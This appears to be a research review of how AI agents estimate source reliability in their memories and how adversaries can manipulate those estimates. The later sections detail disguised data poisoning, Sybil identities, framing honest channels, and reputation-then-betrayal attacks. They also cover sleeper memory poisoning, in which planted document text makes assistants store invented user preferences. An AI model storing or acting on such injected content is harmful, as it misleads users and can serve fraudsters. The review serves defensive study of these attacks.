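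Yang, Xu and colleagues gave five models all the relevant memories and rated their answers on a 20-point scale for qualities such as recognising the conflict and asking useful questions. Even the best model averaged less than 15. The models were better at noticing conflicts than at asking the question that would resolve them. The researchers then had models choose one of six actions before responding: commit to an answer, give a conditional one, ask the user, verify, wait, or suggest a trial the user can reverse. This helped Claude Sonnet 5, especially with changing habits and conflicting sources, but made little overall difference for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

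## Does estimating source reliability make agents more accurate?

An agent with a table of claims can estimate source reliability from the claims alone, from the claims plus a few checked facts, or from a large set of known answers. Researchers have tried all three with language models, and accuracy usually rose. But the gains without known answers came in tests with simulated sources that did not coordinate their errors, and the gains on conflicting personal records relied on known answers for more than two hundred people.

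### No known answers

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park et al., 2024) describes RA-RAG, which applies truth discovery to documents. An ordinary RAG system searches all sources together, so one source can dominate the results by publishing many pages that match the question. RA-RAG searches each source separately, and a language model answers the question from each source's documents alone. If those documents don't contain an answer, the model should reply "I don't know". A second model groups answers that mean the same thing, such as "November 2018" and "11/2018".

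The result is a table with a row for each question and a column for each source. RA-RAG estimates reliability from such a table before it starts work, using a version of the simple method from *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*:

1. Give every source a weight of 1.
2. For each question, choose the answer with the largest total weight.
3. Score each source by the share of its answers that match the chosen ones, ignoring "I don't know".
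4. Set each source's weight to N × score − 1, where N is the number of sources, and go back to step 2 until the weights stop changing.

The original method multiplies each source's score by the number of possible answers. Open questions have no fixed number of answers, so Hwang and colleagues multiply by the number of sources instead, which is the most different answers the sources can give. With nine sources, a score of 0.9 gives a weight of 7.1 and a score of 0.1 gives −0.1, so a source that is nearly always wrong has almost no influence.

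To answer a new question, RA-RAG goes through the sources from most to least reliable, keeps the first four that have an answer, and takes a weighted vote. In one example, it checked six sources for the date a television series would return. Two sources, with estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, gave November 2018. One, with an estimated reliability of 0.89, gave the correct date, November 2017. The other three had no answer. The formula gives November 2018 a total weight of 0.56 + 0.92 = 1.48 and November 2017 a weight of 4.34, so RA-RAG chooses November 2017.

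Hwang and colleagues tested RA-RAG on simulated sources. They used 200 questions from each of three standard sets to estimate reliability and another 1,400 from each to measure accuracy. Each source had documents on 60% of the questions. Honest sources gave the right answer on about 90% of those questions, and false sources on about 10%. The table shows the share of correct answers on one set, Natural Questions, with nine sources and Llama 3 8B as the language model. The last column uses the sources' true reliabilities as weights.

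| False sources | Ordinary RAG | Majority vote | RA-RAG | True reliabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 3 | 50.3% | 68.6% | 71.7% | 71.9% |
| 5 | 40.9% | 55.7% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| 7 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

RA-RAG did no better than a majority vote with one false source, but with seven it was 23 points better and matched the result obtained using the true reliabilities. Its accuracy still fell as false sources replaced honest ones, partly because fewer questions had an honest source. Two honest sources that each cover 60% of the questions leave 16% uncovered.

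The method starts from an equal vote, but it could identify two honest sources among seven false ones because the false sources did not agree on their false answers. GPT-4o-mini wrote nine wrong answers for each question, and every false source picked one at random. With seven false sources, the right answer to a question has 1.5 supporters on average, while the wrong answers have 3.9 in total, or about 0.4 each. Honest sources therefore match the winning answer more often than false ones do, and each round of the algorithm widens the difference.

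If the false sources had all given the same wrong answer, five would have been enough to defeat the method by outvoting the four honest ones from the start. RA-RAG's results therefore apply to bad sources that make different errors, not to sources that copy one another or language models that make the same mistakes.

The test also had more overlapping data than a small team's assistant is likely to have. Each source answered about 120 of the 200 questions used for estimation, and any two sources had about 72 questions in common.

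The reliability estimates also depended on recognising when a source had no answer. When Llama 3 received trivia questions from TriviaQA with irrelevant documents, it often failed to reply "I don't know" as instructed. It answered correctly 26% of the time, presumably from its own knowledge, and made up an answer 23% of the time. A source with no relevant documents could therefore get credit for the model's correct answers. RA-RAG uses another model to check whether the documents support each answer, and replaces unsupported answers with "I don't know". In a test with one honest source and four false ones that covered few questions, this check raised accuracy from 49.0% to 53.7%, compared with 54.1% when using the true reliabilities. An agent that uses a language model to look up facts in a channel's records would need a similar check.

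Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of three real sources: two politicians and a user of the social network X who shares breaking news. They collected 388 claims by one politician and 104 by the other, with verdicts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and checked 244 of the X user's posts by hand. To assess whether each claim was true, the system compared it with the top 20 results from Google News.

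| Source | Estimated reliability | Actual reliability | Claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 0.175 | 0.165 | 94.9% |
| Politician B | 0.539 | 0.606 | 93.2% |
| User of X | 0.660 | 0.738 | 79.5% |

The estimates are close to the actual figures, even for the user of X, although the system misjudged a fifth of that user's posts. It counted some true posts as false and some false ones as true, and these mistakes partly cancelled out. When Hwang and colleagues varied the share of true posts between 10% and 90%, the estimates for this user had a correlation of 0.991 with the actual figures.

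However, the system's task here was easier than an agent's would be. All the questions concerned claims by these three sources, so the system was mostly checking one speaker at a time against the press, rather than deciding which of several equally obscure channels to believe. Journalists write a lot about politicians' claims, and the search results may have included published fact-checks. Hwang and colleagues expect specialised topics to be harder because there are fewer references to compare.

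The models in these tests, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini, date from 2024. Newer models would probably read the documents better, which should help every method, but they would not make it easier to tell honest sources from false ones that agree with each other.

### A few known answers

An agent sometimes learns that a particular record is right or wrong, for example when its user corrects a date. Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, spread such feedback to other documents. Their system, TrustPropRAG, links two documents if they come from the same source, support each other or contradict each other. It then gives each document i a trust score τᵢ between 0 and 1 by minimizing the sum of three terms:

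- w × (τᵢ − τⱼ)² for each pair from the same source or in agreement, which pulls their scores together
- w × (τᵢ + τⱼ − 1)² for each contradictory pair, which pushes their scores apart
- λ × (τᵢ − yᵢ)² for each document with feedback, where yᵢ is close to 1 if the feedback was positive and close to 0 if it was negative

The weight w is the confidence that the link is correct, and λ sets how much the feedback counts.

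Without feedback, the first two terms can't identify the reliable documents, because the links only indicate which documents are reliable or unreliable together. Giving every document a score of 0.5 makes both terms zero, which is their minimum. Replacing every score τ with 1 − τ also leaves both terms unchanged, just as reversing all the answers leaves the likelihood unchanged in Dawid-Skene.

Suppose the office assistant's user confirms the calendar's opening day for the trade fair, 12 May. The other agent's note contradicts the calendar with 14 May, and an e-mail agrees with the note. With yᵢ = 1 for the calendar, all three terms are zero when the calendar scores 1 and the note and the e-mail score 0. One confirmation therefore determines the scores of two other records, even though the e-mail has no direct link to the calendar. Li and Chen prove an upper limit on how far feedback can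 shift another document's score. This limit shrinks by a constant factor with each additional link between the two documents.

The second term works better for facts with two competing values than for facts with many. If three documents give three different dates, each pair is contradictory, so the term pushes each pair's scores toward a sum of 1. Suppose the user confirms one date and the program fixes its score at 1. The other two dates should both get 0, but because they also contradict each other, they each get 1/3 if all the links have equal weight.

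TrustPropRAG ranks documents for a question by adding 60% of each document's trust score to 40% of its relevance score. It passes the top five to the language model along with their trust scores. Li and Chen tested it on 300 questions from each of three question sets. Half of the questions also had invented documents that supported a wrong answer. In the main tests, 30% of the documents had feedback, which they simulated from the known labels.

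In every comparison, TrustPropRAG answered a larger share of questions correctly than the best of five other methods, by 3 to 11 percentage points. Another test measured how much of the gain came from spreading the feedback. The table gives averages over two sets of questions with GPT-4o-mini.

| Method | Correct answers | Factual documents in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 31% | 51% |
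| Feedback without spreading | 36% | 62% |
| Spreading through agreement and contradiction | 44% | 79% |
| Spreading through same-source links as well | 49% | 92% |

The last row probably overstates what an agent would gain from knowing the sources. Li and Chen simulated the sources in these two sets, putting factual documents in some groups and invented ones in others. Every source was therefore entirely right or entirely wrong, so feedback on one document applied to all of that source's other documents. But an office calendar might be right about most meetings and wrong about a few. Pulling all its entries towards the same score could even make the agent doubt correct entries because of one mistake.

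The third row doesn't depend on these sources and still shows a gain of 8 points over using the feedback directly. But the documents with feedback came from the same collection that supplied the answers to the test questions, so feedback on a document about one question could help with the same question through a single contradiction. This is useful for an agent cleaning up its memory after a correction, but it is weaker evidence that an agent can use a few corrections to predict which source will be right about a new fact.

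The amount of feedback mattered less. On one set, feedback on the first 10% of documents (about 80 of 805) produced most of the gain. The system did better with feedback than without it, even when 40% of the feedback was wrong. Strong language models also benefited. With GPT-5, TrustPropRAG answered 85% of TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 53% for ordinary RAG.

### Many known answers

Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky's simulation of conflicting personal records shows what an agent could gain from knowing its sources' typical errors. Each simulated person had five records, such as a planner and a device log. The researchers asked the same 18 questions about each person, such as how many nights the person had slept at least seven hours in the past month. In each of four versions of the simulation, they used the correct answers for 216 people as training data and tested the methods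 on 120 others.

When the true answers are known, a program can learn a confusion matrix for each source without EM. It counts how often each source reported each value for each true answer, and smooths the counts. It then applies Bayes' rule to a new person's records, as in the E-step of Dawid-Skene. The best version learns separate matrices for three kinds of people: those with steady habits, those whose habits changed during the month, and those whose behaviour differs from how they describe themselves. It infers which kind a new person is from the pattern of their records.

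| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 68.8% |
| Fixed corrections for each source's assumed bias | 69.2% |
| Best prompted language model | 70.0% |
| Best single source for each question | 77.3% |
| Confusion matrices | 79.8% |
| Confusion matrices for three kinds of people | 80.3% |

Knowing which source to consult on which question alone added 8.5 of the 11.5 points gained over majority voting. An agent could learn this from fewer known answers than a full set of matrices requires. Using the same source for every question is riskier. The accuracy of such a method varied by 21 points when the researchers changed the strength of the biases and the amount of missing device data, compared with less than 4 points for the best matrices.

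In one case, the matrices corrected a bias shared by three sources. A simulated accountant had cooked 57% of their meals at home, so the right answer was "40% to 69%". The planner and the self-report pointed to 70% or more. So did the activity log, because it recorded food deliveries but not cooking. Only the profile gave the right range, and the device log had no data on food. Majority voting and the best single source got the question wrong, but the matrices gave the right answer because they had learned how these sources err. The researchers chose this case from those where the matrices were right and a leading language model was wrong, so it doesn't show how often the method succeeds.

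Matrices can identify the correct value when no source gave it. In 6.8% of cases, none of the five records contained the correct value. With values read directly from the simulated data, the best matrices got 36% of these cases right, and GPT-5.4 got 1.2%.

The language models might have done worse only because they had to read five long documents. To test this, Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky gave GPT-5.4 the same short table of values that the matrices used. With values that a language model had extracted from the text, GPT-5.4 was right 71.4% of the time and the matrices 80.3%. With values read directly from the data, GPT-5.4 was right 73.5% of the time and the matrices 82.3%. The gap was about 9 points either way, so most of it came from how the two methods resolved the conflicts.

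The gap was 19 points when several sources reported the same quantity, such as hours of sleep, but it disappeared when the question was whether people's behaviour matched their profile.

The matrices had an advantage in this comparison because they had learned from correct answers, while GPT-5.4 had not. In one version of the simulation, where GPT-5.4 read the original documents, adding three solved examples per question raised its accuracy from 68.9% to 75.4%. Part of its disadvantage was therefore a lack of examples.

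Skipping uncertain questions also worked better with the matrices. They give each possible answer a probability, so the program can skip a question if the top two are too close. The researchers set the threshold using another 96 people whose answers were known. The best matrices then answered 78.3% of the questions and got 85.3% of those right. The best language model in this test, GPT-5.4 with a description of the sources' biases, chose when to skip. It answered 95.4% of the questions and got 71.0% of those right. Out of 100 questions, each method gave about 67 or 68 right answers, but the matrices gave about 12 wrong ones and GPT-5.4 about 28. For an assistant that can ask its user when it is unsure, this difference in wrong answers may matter more than the gap in accuracy.

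These results are good evidence for modelling each source's errors separately, but not for estimating those errors without known answers. The confusion matrices came from synthetic people whose true answers were known. For a question about the past 30 days, an agent with a single user would get only one new row a month, which is too little data to estimate five confusion matrices well. Without labels, EM could also converge on the errors that the planner and the self-report share instead of the truth.

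The simulation offers some support for learning the matrices from many consenting users and giving them to each agent as a starting point. With values read directly from the data, 50 labelled people gave an accuracy of 80.9%, compared with 82.3% for all 216. Matrices learned under one set of biases also worked fairly well under others. Accuracy was 1.6 points lower on average, and at most 3.8 points lower, than with matrices learned afresh. We do not know how real people's records differ from these simulated ones.

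### Source names and preset scores

A language model may favour some sources without any record of their past accuracy. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models conflicting information from invented sources. The models preferred information from institutions, such as governments and newspapers, to information from individuals and social media. However, repeating a less credible source's claim could reverse this preference. The researchers' remedy reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

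Preferring institutions is reasonable when an agent knows nothing else about a source. But this preference only distinguishes between types of sources, so it doesn't help an agent judge which of two colleagues is more careful with dates. The effect of repetition is also a problem for agents whose memory holds several summaries of the same record.

Developers can also set credibility scores by hand. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) describes a system that gives each type of source a fixed score, such as 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for governments, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated text. The system multiplies a document's similarity to the question by this score. An AI-generated post with a similarity of 0.8 therefore gets 0.24 and ranks below a peer-reviewed article with a similarity of 0.5, which gets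 0.475.

On ten health questions and 120 documents, the scores raised the share of relevant documents in the top five from 48% to 72%. But a document counted as relevant if it was on the right topic, even if it was false. The share of the top five taken up by ten deliberately misleading documents is a better measure of reliability. It fell only from 32% to 28%, and it rose on two of the ten questions. The test also favoured the method, because all the misleading documents carried labels with low scores. An attacker who could fake a better label would avoid the penalty. The researchers didn't measure whether a language model gave better answers with the reranked documents.

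Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *MMA*, built preset scores into an agent's memory. Their Multimodal Memory Agent gives each retrieved record a confidence score that is a weighted sum of three parts:

- source, a fixed value from a table of source types
- age, a value that halves after a set period
- consensus, a measure of how well similar records with high confidence support this one

The consensus part most resembles truth discovery, but it measures support by how similar two records' numerical representations are. Two notes that give 12 May and 14 May as the opening day of the same fair have almost identical wording, so they may well count as supporting each other. Copies of a record would also count as supporting it.

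The results were mixed. On FEVER, a set of claims to check, the agent was right 59.93% of the time, compared with 59.87% for MIRIX, the memory system it extends. The agent's accuracy also varied less than MIRIX's across three runs. On LoCoMo, the questions about long conversations, a version of the agent without the consensus part gave 298 wrong answers, compared with 317 for MIRIX. The version with all three parts was too cautious.

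Lu and colleagues also wrote a test in which one speaker is usually right and another is usually wrong. When a photo supported the unreliable speaker, the agent reached the right verdict 41% of the time. MIRIX never did, because it always answered "unknown". When nothing could settle the question, "unknown" was the correct answer, so MIRIX scored a perfect 1.00. The agent scored 0.69 when given text descriptions of the images but −0.38 when given the images themselves, because it often treated an irrelevant picture as evidence.

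In the first four sessions of this test, later events confirm or refute what the two speakers say. An agent could have counted these outcomes and learned whom to trust. The Multimodal Memory Agent takes its source scores from a fixed table instead, so the test doesn't show how much counting the outcomes would have helped.

### An untested combination

None of these studies ran truth discovery on a real agent's memory without using known answers. RA-RAG used no known answers, but its main tests used simulated documents. The study with confusion matrices used synthetic personal records and known answers for training. CAMA, Lin and colleagues' system for grouping memories by their evidence, took each agent's past reliability as an input.

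A proper test would need several months of an agent's memory, with the source and original text of every claim. It would also need the true values of a random sample of facts, withheld from the methods until the end. Majority voting is too weak a comparison by itself, since using the best single source for each type of fact beat it by 8.5 points in the simulation. The test should also include choosing the newest value and asking a current language model given every relevant record with its date and source.

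The researchers should also report how many facts had three or more independent sources. If only a few dozen did, even a good method could fail for lack of data, and a poor result would be weak evidence of how the method would perform in a larger organisation's memory.

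## How can an adversary manipulate reliability estimates?

RA-RAG could find two honest sources among seven false ones because the false ones contradicted one another. An adversary can make its false sources agree. Data poisoning means supplying false data crafted to corrupt what a program computes from it. In truth discovery, it changes both the values that the agent believes and the weights that the agent applies to later claims.

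### What the attacker controls

In *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks*, Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues (2020) classify attacks by the attacker's goal and knowledge. An untargeted attack aims to corrupt as many answers as possible, while a targeted attack aims to change a few chosen answers and may leave the rest correct. A black-box attacker sees only the questions its own accounts receive. A white-box attacker also knows the estimation method and every other source's answers, and a grey-box attacker knows part of this.

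Targeted attacks are a greater threat to an office assistant than attacks on its whole memory, because a fraudster gains little from general confusion but a lot from one false bank account number. The attacker may control one or more channels and can usually choose which facts to make claims about. If a fact has no other source, the assistant accepts a false claim about it immediately, even if the attacker's source has no track record. The attacks below matter when honest sources also report on the targeted fact. Researchers have tested most of these attacks on crowdsourced labels, where the attacker controls some of the workers.

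### Why disguise works

Suppose an agent has three honest channels, each correct on 80% of yes/no facts, and a fourth that an attacker controls. If the fourth channel always gives the false answer, Dawid-Skene gives it a negative weight, so the lies help the agent. If it answers at random, its weight is close to zero.

A disguised attacker answers correctly almost everywhere and lies only about the target. If the agent estimates the attacker's accuracy at 0.99, it gives the attacker a weight of ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.60. Three honest channels with a weight of 1.39 each total only 4.16, so the attacker wins a vote it would have lost three to one if every channel counted equally. The agent then counts the lie as correct, so the attacker keeps its high score and the honest channels' scores fall slightly.

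The attacker doesn't have to know the truth about the other facts. The agent scores channels against its own estimates, so the attacker can look accurate just by repeating values that all three honest channels already support. The honest channels agree on 52% of the facts, and the attacker can stay silent about the rest.

With the smoothing used earlier, a channel with n correct claims out of n has a weight of ln(n + 1). The table shows how many claims a channel must make without error before a single lie from it about a yes/no fact outweighs several honest channels.

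| Honest channels that contradict the lie | Correct claims needed if they are 80% accurate | Correct claims needed if they are 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 2 | 16 | 81 |
| 3 | 64 | 729 |
| 4 | 256 | 6,561 |

Sixty-four correct meeting times cost an attacker almost nothing. Several thousand would take years, or would look strange in a small team's memory.

A lone liar has more difficulty falsifying a fact that has more possible values. With ten possible values, the three honest channels have a total weight of 10.75 and the liar has 6.79, because independent channels would rarely agree on the same wrong value. But the assumption that channels are independent also helps liars who coordinate. Two disguised channels that give the same false value have a combined weight of 13.58, which is enough to outweigh the three honest channels.

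### Letting a program choose the lies

Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, wrote a program that decides where malicious workers should lie. It searches for the labels that maximize

number of answers that change + λ × Σ (α + β)

The sum runs over the malicious workers. For each one, α and β are Dawid-Skene's estimates of how often the worker answers yes when the truth is yes, and no when the truth is no. λ sets the weight of a good reputation relative to a changed answer.

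This is a two-level problem because each choice of false labels changes Dawid-Skene's estimates, which determine how good the choice was. The program therefore alternates between running EM on all the labels and shifting each false label in the direction that raises the total. Labels and changed answers are discrete, so the program replaces both with smooth approximations while it searches. The malicious workers end up agreeing with the others where they can't overturn the answer and lying where they can.

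Miao and colleagues tested the attack on three sets of yes/no labels. In one, 64 workers had judged whether the smiles in 2,134 photographs were genuine, with about eight labels per photograph. When 27% of the workers were malicious, the attack changed nearly half of the answers, while random labels and constant contradiction changed few. Even two malicious workers with 250 labels each changed more than 10% of the answers. On a set of tweets with 20 labels each, the attack never changed more than about 2%. Most facts in an agent's memory have far fewer than eight sources.

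These figures compare the answers before and after the attack, and Tahmasebian and colleagues point out that some changes may turn a wrong answer into a right one. The attacker in the main tests knew every honest label. When it knew the labels for only 30% of the items, the attack was weaker but still beat the crude strategies.

### Shifting numbers

In *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021) attacked CRH and the Gaussian Truth Model, which both give more weight to sources whose values are close to the estimates. They framed the attack as a two-level optimization problem. The outer level chooses false values that move the estimates for the target items as far as possible, and the inner level runs the truth discovery method on the honest and false values together. They kept each false value within the range of honest values for its item,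 so a simple outlier check does not detect it.

A small change in a false value moves the estimate by that change times the worker's share of the total weight on the item, so malicious workers gain influence by raising their weight. They give up on targets that they can hardly move and report ordinary values there, which gives them more weight to use on the other targets. When 20% of the workers were malicious, they had higher weights than the honest ones.

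One of the data sets, Emotion, has 700 texts that 38 workers rated for the strength of an emotion, from −100 to 100. With 10% malicious workers, Fang and colleagues report an average estimation error of 93.69 for CRH. This is a mean squared error, and its square root is 9.7, so a typical estimate moved by about 10 points on the 200-point scale. That is a large shift for an attacker who added only about one false rating to the ten honest ones on each target.

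They also tested two defences. The first sorts the claims about an item by value, splits them into groups, takes the weighted average of each group and uses the median of those averages. For example, honest channels might give 50, 58, 60, 61 and 80 minutes for a journey, which average 61.8. If an attacker adds another 80 and all the weights are equal, the plain average rises to 64.8. With three groups of two, the group averages are 54, 60.5 and 80, so the defence returns the median, 60.5.

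The second defence measures how much the estimates would change without each worker, and removes the workers with the most influence before running CRH. It restored more accuracy than the first, but it requires the number of attackers as an input. An agent doesn't have this number, and removing its most influential channel may remove its best one.

Both defences reduced the errors considerably, but neither was enough against many attackers. With 30% malicious workers, the median defence still left a mean squared error of 14.57 on temperature forecasts, which is a root-mean-square error of about 3.8 degrees. The attacks were designed for CRH and the Gaussian Truth Model, so an attacker who knew about the defences could probably cause larger errors.

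### Attacking an unknown method

Keeping an agent's reliability estimation method secret gives limited protection. In *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) designed attacks against one method and then used them on others. Their program, SubPac, also chooses which items to label, favouring those on which honest workers disagree.

They designed attacks against four substitute methods, tested them on eight methods, and measured how many correct answers became wrong. Attacks designed for two kinds of majority voting made at most 6% of Dawid-Skene's correct answers wrong. Attacks designed for Dawid-Skene or a simpler version of it worked much more widely. Averaged over the eight methods, they made 26%, 41%, 11% and 55% of the correct answers wrong on four data sets.

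Malicious workers made up only 3% to 6% of the workforce in these tests, but each could label up to half of the items. On the data set with the 55% result, five such workers could supply about 45% of the labels. An agent should therefore monitor each channel's share of the claims as well as the number of channels.

Knowing the honest labels helped the attackers more than knowing the method. When they saw the honest labels for only 30% of the items, and labelled only those, they spoiled between 0.16% and 1.84% of the correct answers. The disguise was also imperfect, since the malicious workers looked more reliable than normal ones on ten test questions with known answers in only two of the four data sets. This is based on Chen and colleagues' own averages, although their text says that the malicious workers looked more reliable without mentioning the exceptions.

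### Which methods withstand which attacks

Tahmasebian and colleagues compared eight methods under targeted and untargeted attacks. Dawid-Skene was the most robust against workers who lied about everything, although it collapsed once they made up 40% to 50% of the workforce. It was among the weakest against workers who lied only about chosen items, because their honest answers earned them high reliability estimates, which gave their false answers too much weight.

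In the targeted attacks, overall accuracy rose as more malicious workers joined, because these workers answered the untargeted questions correctly. A developer who tracked only overall accuracy would see an improvement while the attack succeeded.

Lying about more items made the attackers easier to detect, and so did lying too often in untargeted attacks. The best level of disguise varied with the method and the data. When the attackers knew the method and all the honest answers, every method lost accuracy faster. More answers per item helped the methods in all cases.

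LAA-S, a neural network that doesn't compute a separate score for each worker, came first in three of the four combinations of goal and strategy and second to Dawid-Skene in the fourth. But it learned from thousands of labels, which a small team's assistant doesn't have.

### Many false identities

An attacker can open many accounts instead of building one good record. Douceur named this the Sybil attack in 2002. *Epistemic Typing as a PostgreSQL Table Access Method* (Maguluri, Kommuri and colleagues, 2026) tested it on the data about online bookshops and authors, using fake shops that all gave the same wrong value. TruthFinder's precision fell from 53% to 12% with five fake shops per book and to 1% with ten. Accu's fell from 53% to 29% with five and to 6% with ten. CRH held up better, with 58% precision at five and 23% at ten.

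They estimate that an attacker needs about as many false identities as there are honest sources behind the most popular correct value. This number was typically four for the books and 14 for a set of labelled tweets. On the tweets, CRH and Accu failed completely with 20 false workers per tweet. The attacker needs fewer false identities when honest sources spell the same value differently. If half the honest shops write "Timothy J O'Leary" and half write "O'Leary, Timothy J.", an attacker needs only about half as many against a method that doesn't merge the two spellings.

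The attack takes so few channels partly because these methods give new sources a high starting accuracy, which in this test was 0.8 for Accu and 0.9 for TruthFinder. Smoothing makes the attack somewhat harder. With smoothing, a new channel whose only claim counts as correct has an accuracy of 2/3 and a weight of 0.69, so an attacker needs seven such channels, rather than four, to beat three established channels that are right 80% of the time.

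Maguluri and colleagues avoid the problem by deciding which sources to trust before they compare any claims. Their database puts shops with long and consistently formatted listings in a higher class, and one claim from that class overrides any number from a lower one. In a related test, the method got 63% of the books right whether the attacker added one false claim per book or ten. But CRH and Accu did better on the tweets when there were few false workers. The method also relies on a history that attackers can't fake, and some signs of quality are easy to fake. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) warns that attackers can inflate download counts, GitHub stars and upvotes to make poisoned data look trustworthy.

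An agent could also try to recognise false identities by their claims. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) groups the suspected adversaries, runs Dawid-Skene on their answers alone, and adds the result to the honest answers as a single extra source. This limits the damage if the grouping is right. But *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) argues that reports alone can't always show which sources are independent. Two people may observe the same thing and write identical reports, and one observation can produce several different-looking reports.

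False identities may be even more effective when a language model weighs the channels. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) found that models make poor use of their peers' track records and rely too much on what those peers say now. An adversary may therefore be able to sway such a model with many new accounts that have no track record.

### Framing an honest channel

An attacker can also lower an honest channel's weight. Say the user has made 20 claims about yes/no facts, and no other channel has reported on ten of them. Truth discovery counts those ten as correct, along with eight of the other ten. With smoothing, the user's accuracy is 19/22 and their weight is 1.85.

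A disguised channel with a weight of 4.60 now contradicts the user on the ten facts that have no other source. The agent believes the channel each time, so it counts only eight of the user's 20 claims as correct. The user's estimated accuracy falls to 9/22 and the weight to −0.37. From then on, the agent treats a "yes" from the user as slight evidence for "no". The attack requires ten false claims, and the attacker's score doesn't fall because the agent accepts them all.

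False identities can do the same in systems where agents rate one another. *Fortytwo* (2025) describes a network of models that rank each other's answers, in which colluding nodes could rank their own group highly and honest nodes poorly. To counter this, the system counts how often each node ranks each other node in the top half, which would happen about half the time by chance, and reduces the weight of pairs with a much higher rate. Two good nodes may also exceed that rate because their answers are good, just as two accurate channels can appear to be copying each other.

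### How many adversaries are too many?

No method can guarantee the right answer from the claims alone once the attacker controls as many channels as the honest side and their records are equally good. If two channels give 12 May as the fair's opening date, two give 14 May, and all four have matching records, either pair could be the honest one. The table of claims is the same in both cases, so any program that uses only the table must be wrong in one of them.

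Majority voting is safe below that limit on any fact that every honest channel gets right. Weighted voting lacks this guarantee but is more accurate when nobody is attacking. In the example with accuracies of 0.99 and 0.80, the attacker needed only a quarter of the channels. In a simulation from *Confident in the Crowd* (2021), weighted majority voting became less accurate than plain majority voting when about 30% of the workers were adversaries. Two probabilistic methods stayed accurate until adversaries made up about 35% of the workers, although their results varied more from run to run.

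These percentages depend on how the adversaries behave, so an agent can't safely treat them as limits. *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (2020) is part of research on recovering reliability from agreement scores when adversaries have corrupted some of them. In the same year, Tahmasebian and colleagues still listed measurable guarantees against poisoning as an open question.

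### Building a record and betraying it

A disguised attacker may tell the truth and lie in the same week. An attacker may also be honest for months and start lying when the reward is large enough, or take over an honest account and immediately gain its good record.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this attack in *MiniRep*, using groups of ten language-model agents, three of them malicious, that answer the same questions. In one example, three agents with high reputations give the wrong centre for a circle and the other seven give the right one. An agent that weights votes by past accuracy can accept the wrong answer. With log-odds weights, for instance, three agents with an accuracy of 0.99 have a total weight of 13.8, while seven with an accuracy of 0.80 have 9.7.

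MiniRep, a proposed system, checks each new answer before applying the agents' reputations. It compares the answers with one another, has a small language model judge whether each is correct, and looks for signs of manipulation. It also limits the total weight of agents that run on the same underlying model.

On competition mathematics, MiniRep was right 62.0% of the time under attack, compared with 54.4% for the best of seven other methods. Without attackers, it led 66.8% to 59.3%. The lead was almost the same in both cases, so much of it probably came from better answer selection rather than resistance to attacks. In eight programming tests where the attackers first built a reputation, MiniRep beat the best alternative five times, tied twice and lost once. When it won, it led by 1 to 3 points on 100 problems.

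A channel can keep most of its weight after it is caught lying. A channel with 98 correct claims has a weight of 4.60, and one detected lie lowers it only to 3.90, because the model treats the lie as a chance error. The channel can no longer outvote three honest channels that are each 80% accurate, but it can still outvote two. Forgetting old evidence faster would limit how much weight a channel can accumulate, but it would also let the attacker rebuild a lost reputation sooner.

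Keeping separate scores for different types of fact makes it harder for an attacker to earn trust and then exploit it, since a hundred correct meeting times would no longer make a lie about a bank account more credible. But the attacker may not need to build a record. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes attackers who take over agents with low reputations and use them to mislead an agent with a high one. Users then trust the false recommendation because it comes from the reputable agent.

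## How does false information enter an agent's memory under a trusted name?

An attacker can exploit a trusted channel's good record by getting a false claim into the agent's memory under that channel's name, without building such a record or taking over an account. In ordinary prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads, and the model must read that text each time for the attack to work. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) points out that memory poisoning needs only one successful write. The agent can then retrieve the false entry whenever a later task resembles it.

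A reliability estimator can use only the source that the memory records for each claim. The table shows how that source can differ from the real one.

| Route into memory | Real source | Source the memory may record |
|---|---|---|
| Web page or document | its author | the user or the assistant |
| E-mail or calendar invitation | the sender | the mail or calendar tool |
| Requests from another user of a shared memory | that user | the agent's own past work |
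| The agent's summaries | any of the above | the agent |

No source in the last column has a poor record. The estimator could rate a source as unreliable only if the memory kept the original website or sender and that source had already given wrong information. An attacker can avoid a poor record by using a new address.

### Documents that become facts about the user

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied an attack they call sleeper memory poisoning. An attacker adds text to a document, and when an assistant reads the document for its user, the text makes it store an invented fact about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand. The stored fact has no effect until a later conversation touches on that subject.

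By then, a stranger's instruction has become a statement about what the user wants. An agent that ignores commands in web pages may still act on that statement. If the memory records the user as the source, the statement also gets the weight given to the user's own statements, and no other source is likely to contradict it.

The researchers combined 700 false memories with documents of 15 kinds, including news articles, legal filings and code. Of these, 500 concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or background, and 200 were designed to change how the agent used its tools. When the models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the memories about the user, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64%, the lowest share among six models. The models stored between 6.5% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 97% (GPT-5.4) of the memories about tool use. The researchers also tried some of the successful attacks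 on the public websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi, where 70 of 75 attempts worked.

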